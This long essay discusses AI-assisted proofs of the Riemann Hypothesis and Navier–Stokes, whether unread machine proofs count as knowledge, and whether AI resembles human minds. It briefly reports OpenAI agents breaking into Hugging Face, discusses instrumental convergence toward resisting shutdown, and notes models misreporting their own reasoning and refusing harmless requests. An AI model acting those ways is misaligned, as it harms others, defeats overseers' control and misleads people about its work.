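### The Riemann Hypothesis

Riemann's zeta function starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

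which mathematicians extend to almost every complex number s. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that at every other zero, the real part of s is exactly one half. This would mean that prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they can be.

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he had proved the hypothesis and a more general version of it with Claude. He posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, but no ordinary proof, because the machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. The first news reports correctly said that nobody had independently confirmed the result. Understanding AI reports that on the same day he and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's.

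*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) confirmed the proof the next day. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, so nobody had to rely on Alpöge's wording. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly this statement. Several kernels accepted the proof. Two of them have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

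Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked the proof separately. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden assumption. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. It passed Rubinstein's checks the next day.

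The proof is therefore about as certain as computers can make it, although people have yet to produce a complete readable version. Before the Clay Institute awards its prize, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and the solution must gain general acceptance, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

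We know less about how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. Hindustan Times says Alpöge started from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, and Alpöge says he found a substitute, a long chain of mathematical transformations. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Claude suggested how long the chain should be. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

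So a person chose the problem and much of the approach, and Claude supplied crucial steps. But this is mostly Alpöge's account, and he works for the company that makes Claude. Checking a proof in Lean doesn't show who thought of it. Alpöge also admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them comes from a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense".

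No published proof existed for Claude to copy. However, Understanding AI reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft of a different proof without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. Those mathematicians are still working through it. If it is correct, a person also proved the hypothesis at about the same time.

### The record outside mathematics

AI systems have produced important results in other sciences too. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks, and two of its creators received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. AlphaFold is a specialised system. Language models can in principle work on any question, but they have a weaker record in open-ended research.

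On 23 September, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. Later that month, the *New York Times* article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If those findings contained the main idea, Claude got it from the prompt. Claude may still have helped with the analysis, but the case isn't good evidence that it made a discovery of its own.

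Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided this problem by using research questions from two unpublished AI papers, whose answers a model could not have read. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be hard to satisfy when someone else tackles their question. But the agents could do the programming, so their difficulty seems to have been with research judgement.

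The best evidence on AI-generated research ideas comes from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), by Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford University. They asked 49 researchers to write proposals about language models and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate others on the same topics. Reviewers who didn't know which were which rated the model's ideas higher for novelty, at an average of 5.64 out of 10 compared with 4.84 for the researchers' ideas, but slightly lower for feasibility. Only about 200 of every 4,000 ideas the model generated were distinct.

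Si and colleagues then tested how well the ideas worked in practice. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, either a person's or the model's, and wrote a short paper about the results. New reviewers scored the papers without knowing the source of the idea. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the people's ideas on every measure. The model's advantage disappeared, and the people's ideas scored higher on several measures.

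The first study alone would have suggested that the model was better at coming up with ideas. But an idea can look novel because nobody has tried it, and it may be untried because it doesn't work. Newer models may do better, but reviewers' ratings of their proposals wouldn't be enough to show whether they do.

### Why cheap checking may explain the difference

A correct proof is usually much easier to check than to find. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. If a program can check every attempt, the chance of at least one success in 500 is

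1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993.

The 499 failures used only computing time. If the attempts were instead research ideas that each took a person 100 hours to test, testing 500 would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work.

A quick but unreliable check doesn't help much. Suppose reviewers accept every good idea but also one in twenty bad ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are good, they would accept the 10 good ones and about 50 bad ones, without knowing which were which.

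Checking also affects what models learn, since reinforcement learning with checked answers favours subjects like mathematics. AlphaFold had a similar advantage, because its makers could train and test it on more than 100,000 protein shapes that scientists had already measured.

The difference may also exist because a proof doesn't require a laboratory and because AI companies have put a lot of money into famous mathematical problems. Easy checking can't be the whole explanation. Mathematicians have always been able to check short proofs, yet the Riemann Hypothesis stayed open for 167 years. A checker helps only if the model produces good ideas fairly often. If each attempt had a one in a trillion chance of success, 500 attempts would almost certainly fail.

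If easy checking matters as much as it seems to, language models should also do well outside mathematics wherever a program can score the results. AlphaEvolve provides some evidence for this. It improved how Google assigns jobs to computers in its data centres, which DeepMind says recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Models should do less well at the parts of mathematics that no program can score, such as deciding which questions are worth asking, and people chose the question in nearly all the cases above.

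An August result from Anthropic is a partial exception. The company asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reports that Claude failed but made significant progress on a related problem, which Anthropic calls an unintended by-product. Claude offered to write up its findings and recommended that a number theorist check them, so Alpöge and a colleague did. Claude also worked with another employee to produce a Lean proof. Lean could confirm that the theorem was true, but number theorists had to judge how it related to earlier work.

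## Whether a proof that nobody understands is knowledge

Two weeks after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, mathematicians were complaining that they had learned almost nothing from it. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes James Maynard of Oxford, who found it very hard to get any human understanding from the 166-page paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown said the paper doesn't separate the important parts from the routine ones. Yet few mathematicians thought the proof was wrong, because the Lean code that came with it compiled.

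Mathematicians had good reason to believe that a smooth force can make the equations break down, but they couldn't say much about why. On one view this is already knowledge, because a true and checked statement counts whether or not anyone understands it. Others think that mathematicians seek understanding, or that knowledge belongs to a community that can use, criticise and extend a result.

### Knowledge without a knower

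Karl Popper's view that knowledge can exist apart from anyone's mind is the most permissive of the three. In a 1967 lecture, "Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject", he imagined a computer that prints books of logarithms. Libraries buy the books, but nobody ever looks at many of the figures. He held that each figure is still objective knowledge.

He did require that someone could in principle understand a book's contents. OpenAI's paper seems to meet this requirement, since experts can read it if they have enough time. The meaning of "in principle" is less clear for the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which has 17 million lines of code.

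In *The Epistemological AI Turn*, Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026) take the opposite view, that knowledge requires a subject who believes something and that a database or a model can be said to know something only by analogy. Popper could accept most of this, because he never claimed that a book of logarithms believes anything. The disagreement is largely about whether to call true, usable statements "knowledge" if nobody believes them.

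A more serious problem for Popper's view is that it makes knowledge too easy to produce. A simple program could start from the axioms and list every possible proof, shortest first. Given unlimited time, it would print a proof of every provable theorem. Every proof would be correct, but mathematicians would want hardly any of them, because most would establish facts as dull as 1 + 1 = 2.

### Understanding and knowing

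William Thurston, an American geometer, wrote in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1993) that people new to computers sometimes print the first 10,000 primes, only to find that they didn't really want the list. He thought they wanted understanding instead. He rejected the picture of mathematicians as people who turn definitions into theorems, partly because it doesn't explain where their questions come from. He preferred to ask how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics.

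His main example is the derivative, which measures how fast something changes. You can think of it as the slope of a curve, a speed, a rule that turns x² into 2x, or what you see when you look at a curve through stronger and stronger microscopes. Someone who has learned only the formal definition could check a calculation without realising that a car's speedometer shows a derivative.

Philosophers also distinguish understanding from knowing. Duncan Pritchard imagines a house that burns down because of faulty wiring, and a father who tells his young son the cause. The boy knows why the house burned down, but he doesn't understand how wiring could cause a fire. Alison Hills describes understanding as a set of abilities, such as putting an explanation into your own words and applying the same reasoning to a similar case. Someone who trusts Lean about Navier–Stokes is worse off than the boy,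 because she knows that the equations can break down but can't name the cause.

*Epistemic Value of Proof* goes further than Thurston, arguing that formal correctness isn't the goal of an ordinary proof and that a formal error matters because it is a sign of faulty reasoning. But correctness can be valuable without understanding. Mathematicians had proved many theorems of the form "if the Riemann Hypothesis is true, then …". Once Lean verified the hypothesis, they could drop the "if" from all of them, although nobody could yet read the whole proof.

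### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had a similar argument after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. They showed that it would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then spent over a thousand hours showing that it could not contain any of them. If it did, you could shrink the map, colour the smaller map with four colours, and use that colouring to colour the original with four. So there is no smallest map that needs five colours, and therefore no map that needs five.

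Appel and Haken accepted that nobody could check their proof of the four color theorem without a computer. They thought someone, perhaps a bright high school student, might one day find a short proof, but also that a traditional proof might not exist.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematical knowledge is. *Revisiting ‘The New 4CT Problem’* explains that a proof traditionally gives certain knowledge that doesn't depend on experience, and is surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it. Nobody had gone through the computer's part of this proof. Tymoczko concluded that people believed that part because they had evidence that the machine worked, much as they believe the result of an experiment, and that anyone who called the theorem proved had to accept a new concept of proof.

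He compared this to an imaginary community of mathematicians on Mars. Their greatest member, Simon, has produced many brilliant proofs. Simon then starts announcing results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to check, and the others begin to write "Simon says" as a justification.

Paul Teller replied that surveying a proof is how we find out that we have one, not part of what makes it a proof. Others replied that mathematicians have always relied on experience. Someone who works through a ten-page calculation by hand trusts that she remembered and copied each line correctly. These replies seem right, but they don't fully answer the worry about Simon, because nobody can repeat what Simon does the way they can repeat a calculation.

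People have repeated the work on the four-colour theorem. In the 1990s another team found a simpler proof with 633 arrangements, which still needed a computer. In 2005 computer scientists completed a formal version that the proof checker Coq accepted. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) treats such episodes as little cause for concern, pointing out that mathematicians have adapted to technological challenges to their standard of proof before.

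But mathematicians didn't stop looking for better proofs of the four-color theorem. Thurston thought the original controversy reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof" and had little to do with doubt about the theorem. Later events support him. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) reports that mathematicians have gained important insights into graphs, the networks of points and lines that can represent maps, by returning to a problem they had already solved.

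The four-color theorem has an important limitation as a precedent for Navier–Stokes. Appel and Haken designed the argument, so they understood its plan even though they couldn't survey every case. A determined expert can survey the 166 pages of OpenAI's paper, but its readers couldn't yet explain the plan. Tymoczko's standard therefore counts more against the 1976 proof, while Thurston's counts more against OpenAI's.

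### Proof digestion

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) considers what mathematicians want when they solve problems. He starts with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible. Wrong answers would count toward that goal, so someone must also verify the proofs. Proofs that nobody can follow would still count, so someone must write them up clearly. Other mathematicians then have to accept the result and work it into their own research. Finally, the result should get its "right proof rather than its first proof" and a place in the textbooks.

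Until now, a person who solved a hard problem usually understood the solution and could teach it to others, so counting solved problems was a fair way to measure progress. Tao expects the count to become misleading once AI companies aim at it directly. He predicts "proof indigestion", in which machines produce proofs faster than people can check, explain and absorb them. He wants mathematicians to give more credit for that work and less for being first to solve a problem.

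Tao's rule of thumb is that authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on a result shouldn't publish it. He adds, "A proof that no human can properly explain should be viewed as incomplete." *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) applies this to the Navier–Stokes proof and notes that Tao posted his text three weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

A computer may already have verified the proofs Tao calls "incomplete", so he doesn't mean that they are false or doubtful. His rule about publishing is harder to defend, because some true theorems may have no proof that a person could explain, and the rule would keep them out of journals forever. It would have allowed Appel and Haken's proof, though, because they could give a good talk on their strategy.

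A model that explained its proof well could satisfy Thurston, whose standard is about what people come to understand. Students often learn theorems from teachers who didn't discover them. But good prose might not be enough. Tao complains that AI-written mathematics dwells on trivial steps and hurries through the interesting ones. He expects that to improve but also thinks a proof can be too polished. Human authors who struggle with a step tend to leave traces, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that help the reader see where to slow down. Tao found some of the mathematician Jean Bourgain's papers frustrating, but he learned how Bourgain thought by working through them.

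Developers could train a model to mark the steps in a proof that people would find difficult. These may not be the steps that were difficult for the model.

Tao also values authors' stories about their false starts, but a model's account of how it reached a result is less trustworthy, as when Claude claimed to have carried the 1. However, an explanation of why a theorem is true can be correct even if the story of its discovery is invented. Human authors often leave that story out. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, notes Timothy Gowers' concern that finished proofs commonly omit the moves that led to them.

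Understanding may also take effort. Tao told The New York Times that using AI to solve problems is like having machines lift your weights at the gym. If so, even a good explanation won't give readers understanding unless they work at it, which they can do by attempting each step before looking at the model's version. The best test would be whether readers who had studied the explanation could give Tao's expert-level talk and then adapt the method to a related problem. One could give the model the same test, and on Hills' account, doing well would be evidence that it understands the proof.

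### What a community can know

No mathematician understands everything she relies on. The blog post *Thurston on mathematical proof* (2013) quotes Thurston's recollection of learning as a graduate student that he could cite theorems his field accepted without reading every paper behind them. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, takes up more than 10,000 pages by about 100 authors. Although perhaps nobody has ever understood the whole proof, somebody understood each part.

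*A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) says it is unclear what it would mean for a community to know a result whose proof no person has read. The answer may depend on what the community wants to do with the result. Anyone can use the Navier–Stokes theorem by citing it, and outsiders have criticised its proof by finding places where the paper and the code don't match. Extending a proof without knowing why it works is harder.

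*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) insists that a machine's proof becomes mathematics only after people have criticised it and made it part of their understanding. It appeals to the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought that proofs help people to improve their concepts. Lakatos's main example was a formula of Leonhard Euler's, which says that for a solid with flat faces,

corners − edges + faces = 2.

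For a cube, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. There was a proof that every solid gives 2, but a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. When mathematicians asked which step of the proof fails for the hollow cube, they found they had been assuming something about what a solid is. The proof assistant Lean would have required a definition of "solid" at the start, but people would still have had to decide which definition was worth having.

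### Taking a machine's word for it

Most people who believe the Navier–Stokes result will never study the proof. David Hume thought we should believe testimony only to the extent that experience shows such witnesses are usually right. The philosopher Tyler Burge argues instead that we may accept what we are told unless we have reason to doubt it, and he has extended this view to computers.

There is reason to doubt proofs from language models. OpenAI reports Tao's warning that AI can produce arguments that look polished but have a weak step that is hard to spot. So even Burge's principle doesn't justify accepting a model's proof on trust, and a reader needs evidence that the model is reliable on that kind of problem.

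Asking more models helps less than one might hope. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes giving a promising argument to two or three other models and asking them to find what is wrong with it. He then reads it critically himself, because he doesn't treat the models' agreement as a vote that settles the matter. Suppose each of three models misses a certain kind of mistake 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, all three would miss it only

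0.1³ = 0.001

of the time, or once in a thousand. If they all miss it for the same reason, the figure is still one in ten. Idrissi says that models' errors are not independent.

*Proof in the time of machines* (2023) asks on what basis we might trust a machine-checked proof more than an ordinary one. A good basis is that anyone can repeat a check done in Lean, even with a different kernel. Tao adds that the correctness of such a proof no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence.

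In *When is a computer proof a proof?*, Paulson (2023) thinks people are right to be uneasy about depending wholly on software. He rejects the comparison with astronomers who trust a telescope, because observational error has always been part of empirical science. His example is a search for a pattern of 111 points and 111 lines in which any two points share exactly one line and any two lines meet in exactly one point. A computer search in 1989 found that no such pattern exists, which has major implications for combinatorics, although nobody can check the proof by hand. Curtis Bright and colleagues later confirmed the answer with a SAT solver, but they also found inconsistencies in the earlier searches, so the second check was worth doing.

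A person who relies on Lean also relies on experts to check that the code states the intended theorem. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) notes that Lean can certify "a flawless proof of a subtly different theorem". A newspaper reader who believes the Navier–Stokes proof therefore trusts those experts and Lean's kernel, but nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof. Someone who accepts a chatbot's fluent paragraph about history or medicine usually has no such protection, a danger that Quattrociocchi and colleagues call Epistemia.

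### What the knowledge is for

People who think that models know things as we do can use Popper's view to count a checked proof as knowledge before anyone has read it. But Popper's view doesn't help them show that the model knows the theorem, because his view also implies that a machine that prints logarithms produces knowledge. To show that the model knows the theorem, they need the view that understanding is a set of abilities, and evidence that models have those abilities.

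Deutsch needs to emphasise understanding for a different reason, to distinguish explanatory knowledge from other knowledge. He thinks genes contain knowledge, so he has to accept that there can be knowledge nobody understands. But he can still say that a proof that explains nothing to anyone is not explanatory knowledge.

Farrell and colleagues see models as a way of passing on what people know. Their position fits best with the community view that a model's output becomes knowledge as people take it up. Quattrociocchi and colleagues need a stricter version of that view, because they object to accepting any answer, even a true one, without evaluating it.

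Whether a model understands its own proof is a factual question, but much of the argument over Navier–Stokes is about what people want a proof to do. Someone deciding whether to keep trying to prove that the motion always stays smooth only needs to know that the result is true. Tristan Buckmaster, who worked on the problem with Alpöge, needs to know why the equations break down. He told NPR that deeper insight into them could provide a new toolkit for understanding fluids, and so lead to better models of turbulence.

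Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* argues that mathematics is as much about cultivating a community of experts as about solving problems. On that view, OpenAI could have done harm by racing to overtake an academic researcher, even if its proof is correct. *The Wandering Must Continue* warns that if machines can both generate and verify proofs, funding bodies may decide that they no longer need to pay for human comprehension. That would make sense only if they wanted just a list of true theorems, which would not give Buckmaster his toolkit.

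## What likeness or difference implies about ability, motives and consciousness

People who argue about whether models think as we do usually care about what the answer would imply. If models reason like people, they may also want power or feel pain. If they don't reason like people, they may never match our best scientists, or we may not need to worry about the damage they could do. Nearly all of these arguments from analogy leave out a premise.

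### How an argument from analogy works

In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets resemble the Earth. They orbit the Sun, get light from it and turn on an axis, and several have moons. He concluded that it was not unreasonable to think that living things inhabit them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of such arguments: two things are alike in some known respects and one has a further feature, so the other has that feature or a similar one.

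Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, set out such comparisons in two columns, one for each thing compared. The known likenesses are the positive analogy, and the known differences, such as the colder climate of Mars, are the negative analogy. The neutral analogy is what is still unsettled, such as whether Mars has life. The economist John Maynard Keynes had introduced these terms in 1921. Hesse thought that the connections within each column matter as well as the likenesses across them, so she required a causal connection between the known likenesses and the feature being inferred. Mars's moons, for example, help Reid's argument only if the Earth's moon has something to do with life on Earth.

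Requiring a known causal connection between the observed likenesses and the predicted one is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, such as the colour of its light and its crooked path. Metal points attract electricity, so he predicted that they would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and this attraction.

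A closer likeness can make an argument from analogy weaker. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps they live on Mars. Mars today resembles Antarctica more than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold makes life harder, so the argument is stronger for life on early Mars, even though the likeness is weaker. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* likewise observes that when two things share many properties, that alone doesn't support the conclusion that they share any particular other one.

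The philosopher Paul Bartha replaces Hesse's requirement with two conditions. First, the likenesses must be clearly connected to the further feature in the better-known case. Second, there must be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the other case, and no known difference that would break it.

### Why aircraft can outfly birds

Aircraft do not fly as birds do, but it does not follow that they cannot outfly birds. Both have wings and are heavier than air, and the known difference is that birds flap. In 1900, that difference did not settle how fast, high and far an aircraft could go.

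To apply Bartha's test, we have to ask how flapping helps a bird fly well. Flapping pushes the bird forward, and the air moving past its wings then helps to hold it up, which is why an albatross can glide a long way without flapping. A bird needs lift, thrust and control, and flapping is one way to get thrust. A propeller or a jet engine also provides thrust, so a machine that doesn't flap may still fly well, and the argument fails. It would need the further premise that only flapping could provide enough thrust. LeConte made a similar mistake in 1888, when he treated a limit on muscles as a limit on machines.

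"Outfly" also combines several abilities. An airliner cruises at about 900 kilometres an hour, more than twice as fast as a diving peregrine falcon, but it can't land on a branch. A bird can, partly because it keeps changing the shape and angle of its wings as it slows down. The difference in method does matter for landing, so we have to compare one ability at a time.

A likeness also supports some inferences and not others. A bird's wing loses lift if it meets the air at too steep an angle, and we can infer that an aircraft's wing will too, because the loss depends on how air flows over a wing. Aircraft also need fuel, much as birds need food, but we don't infer that aircraft feel hunger.

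To conclude from a likeness that models share a further human feature, such as an ability, a motive or consciousness, we must assume that models also have whatever gives people that feature. Concluding from a difference that models lack the feature takes a stronger assumption, that nothing else could provide it.

### From human skills to general ability and human pace

An olympiad medal may be weaker evidence of general ability in a model than in a teenager. Spearman found that people who are good at one mental skill tend to be good at others, but there is reason to doubt that this holds for models, because developers train them narrowly for particular skills.

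Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* attributes a related assumption to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler. The post objects that stages of schooling can measure intelligence only if children move along a single scale as they grow up. GPT-4 fits such a scale badly, because it could write a passable legal essay but did worse than children aged three to seven at choosing a substitute for a missing tool.

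The premise has some support, since scores on different tests tend to rise together as developers release better models. But we can't infer from this general trend how a particular model will do on an untested task. The agents that did all the engineering for two AI papers didn't produce results the papers' authors would accept, which is a good reason to test each ability separately.

Many human limits don't come from the way we think. A mathematician has to sleep, and her students can't inherit her memory when she dies, but neither fact has much to do with how she proves theorems. So even if models think as we do, that doesn't by itself support the reassuring conclusion some people draw, that models may stay near human levels of ability and improve at a human pace.

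A company can run thousands of copies of a trained model at once. If all of the roughly 10,000 agents in the group that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 hours, about 440 years of full-time work for one person. The total would be the same even if each agent reasoned exactly as a person does.

Limits that come from the task itself apply to both people and AI systems. Neither can solve a Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs in fewer than 1,048,575 moves. A medical trial that has to follow patients for five years takes five years, whether a person or an AI system designs it.

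### Whether intelligence brings motives with it

People who reason well also want food, company and respect, and they usually want to go on living. To expect the same of a model, we would have to assume that reasoning produces these wishes. But hunger comes from having a body, and mice try hard to stay alive though they can reason very little.

A model could also pick up something like human motives from its training text, in which people plead for their lives and take revenge. An agent acting out a story about a computer fighting its operators could do as much damage as one that was really afraid. But this prediction depends on what that text contains, so it would hold even if the model reasoned nothing like us.

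The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives a general reason to separate ability from motives. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. For example, a chess program searches for moves that lead to positions with a high score. If a programmer puts a minus sign in front of the score, the program will search just as skilfully for moves that lose.

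The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not which ones developers are likely to produce. It implies that a very intelligent machine need not be kind, and need not be ambitious or cruel either.

Whether the orthogonality thesis holds depends largely on what "intelligence" means. According to Quanta Magazine, Bostrom never defined it precisely, but adopted an idea that the AI researcher Stuart Russell later put into words. Roughly, something is intelligent if it chooses actions that it can expect to achieve its objectives, given what it has perceived. The thesis follows almost automatically from this definition, which doesn't require any ability to judge the objectives.

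David Hume held a similar view of human reason. He called it "the slave of the passions", meaning that we use reason to satisfy our desires but it doesn't determine what they are. Immanuel Kant thought reason could also judge what we should want. The philosopher Sasha Mudd defends Kant in an Aeon essay, *Why real intelligence is something more than optimisation*. Science and Culture's *The Exceptional Place of Human Reason* (2026) quotes the essay at length. Mudd describes a lecture in which a computer scientist said that language models optimise, get better at it through experience, and are therefore intelligent. She replies that this leaves out our use of reason to consider whether a goal is "worthy of us".

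On Kant's view, this includes asking whether one could will a plan without contradiction. Suppose you borrow money by making a promise you don't intend to keep. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises, so your plan works only if other people don't follow it. Mudd adds that a rational being can act for the sake of a future it has imagined for itself, such as a reformed law, whereas earlier states alone determine what a mechanical being does.

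If Kant is right, a fully rational machine would be able to reject a bad goal. But Bostrom's thesis is about skill at achieving goals, and Mudd thinks this skill alone is not reason in Kant's sense. So Mudd and Bostrom could agree that a machine with only this skill won't evaluate whether its goal is worth pursuing. They could disagree about a machine that also had reason in Kant's sense.

Even a rational machine might behave badly. A student can write a flawless exam answer about why cheating is wrong while copying part of it from her neighbour. A follower of Hume would say that she understands the argument but doesn't care enough to act on it. A Kantian would say that she is being irrational, which may be true but doesn't stop her from cheating. To predict that a rational machine will be good, we have to assume that seeing a reason to do something is enough to make it act, which often isn't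 the case for people.

In a commentary, Downes (2026) disagrees with Mudd's argument and adds that Hume also credited people with a moral sense, which her essay doesn't discuss. So Hume can explain how people condemn a goal, although he attributes the condemnation to feeling. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, which has some of the same effects as a moral sense. But they could also train it to refuse harmless ones, so the refusals don't show that the model has judged anything for itself.

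### From thinking to feeling

To be conscious is to have experiences, such as tasting coffee or being in pain. Reasoning and consciousness are only loosely connected even in people, so a model that reasons may not be conscious. A newborn can feel pain without being able to reason about it, and adults recognise faces without being aware of how they do it. According to Mint's *AI versus German philosophers* (2026), the philosopher Rüdiger Safranski accepts that machines will outdo us in many intellectual fields but denies that they are conscious.

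To decide whether he is right, we need to know what produces experience. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues adopt the working hypothesis that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness. They draw 14 indicator properties from several scientific theories of consciousness, including the kind of workspace that global workspace theory describes and a way for a system to monitor which of its own perceptions are reliable. The more of these properties a system has, the stronger the case that it is conscious.

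Butlin, Long and colleagues judge whether an AI system might be conscious by how it works, not by how cleverly it behaves, because a model that learned from human text can describe feelings it doesn't have. Their hypothesis allows consciousness to be inferred from the right kind of processing. They concluded that no system of the time was a strong candidate, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one. Gurnee and colleagues have since reported a workspace in Anthropic's models that is relevant to some of the indicators of consciousness, though it differs from the brain's workspace in several ways.

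In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, not only on processing. Brains constantly predict and regulate the state of the body, such as its heartbeat and blood chemistry, and Seth thinks that emotions and the basic feeling of being alive come from this process. He also argues that we can't separate what a brain does from what it is made of as neatly as we can separate a program from a computer. If so, a computer that ran the brain's "program" would still lack something the brain has.

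Seth thinks consciousness is more like a storm, which doesn't make anything wet when it is simulated, than like a calculation, which is still a real calculation when it is simulated. Functionalists think the reverse. The evidence doesn't settle this, because every being we confidently consider conscious is both alive and has a brain that processes information. People born without a cerebellum, which normally contains most of a person's neurons, are still conscious. This suggests that living brain tissue isn't enough for consciousness and that its organisation matters, but it doesn't show that the same organisation would be enough in a machine. Bartha's first condition is therefore not met. Until researchers know what connects thinking with experience in people, they can't tell whether the connection extends to models.

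Something has moral status if how we treat it matters for its own sake. Getting from consciousness to moral status takes another premise, and many philosophers use one about suffering. A conscious being that saw colours but never minded anything might be impossible to harm. Kant instead bases moral status on the ability to choose one's own ends, and Deutsch bases it on the ability to create explanations. On either view, a machine could have moral status without feeling anything, but skill at mathematics wouldn't be enough to show that it had that status.

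### What a difference rules out

The Conversation's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* argues that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, while AI systems process information in isolation. It concludes that this difference makes the claim that AI will surpass us much less convincing. That follows only if the abilities in question require a body and a social life.

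As with flapping, we can ask what a community does for a mathematician. It gives her earlier results, other people's ideas and criticism. A model gets earlier results from its training text, the Navier–Stokes agents received ideas from other groups, and Lean provides one kind of criticism. So this difference doesn't limit how well AI can prove theorems. It may matter much more for comforting a frightened child, or for building and testing a wing. The article is also right that people achieve most things together, so a model that does better than any single mathematician hasn't necessarily matched what mathematicians achieve as a group.

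Something can cause harm without wanting to, as smallpox did when it killed hundreds of millions of people. People overlook this when they infer from difference that models are harmless because a program that only predicts text can't want to hurt anyone. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported on the OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. People could see that the agents had done damage without settling whether they knew anything.

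Drew Clark, in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, explains why a machine might defend itself even if it had no fear of death. Clark writes that this takes only "competence aimed at a goal", because almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to stay switched on and acquire resources. A robot that has to fetch coffee, for example, can't do it while switched off.

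The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* argues that we can't predict what a machine will do without knowing whether it really wants things. It criticises Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, for treating whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win as a question of how to define the word.

You can predict that Stockfish will take an undefended queen without deciding whether it wants to win. You can also predict that it won't try to stop you from unplugging the computer, because its goal doesn't extend beyond the board. So The Hinternet is right that the question is about more than a word, because it matters what a system pursues and what it does when someone interferes. But researchers can study both without knowing whether the system feels any desire.

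A better reason for reassurance would be that a system lacks the means to do much harm, which doesn't depend on whether it thinks differently from us. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* points out that physicists don't run the world, and that political leaders are powerful mainly because many people accept their authority. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor. A brilliant model with no money, passwords or followers would also have little power. One reader replies that copies of a model can share what they learn and work as a group, which is a reason to be careful about what access they get.

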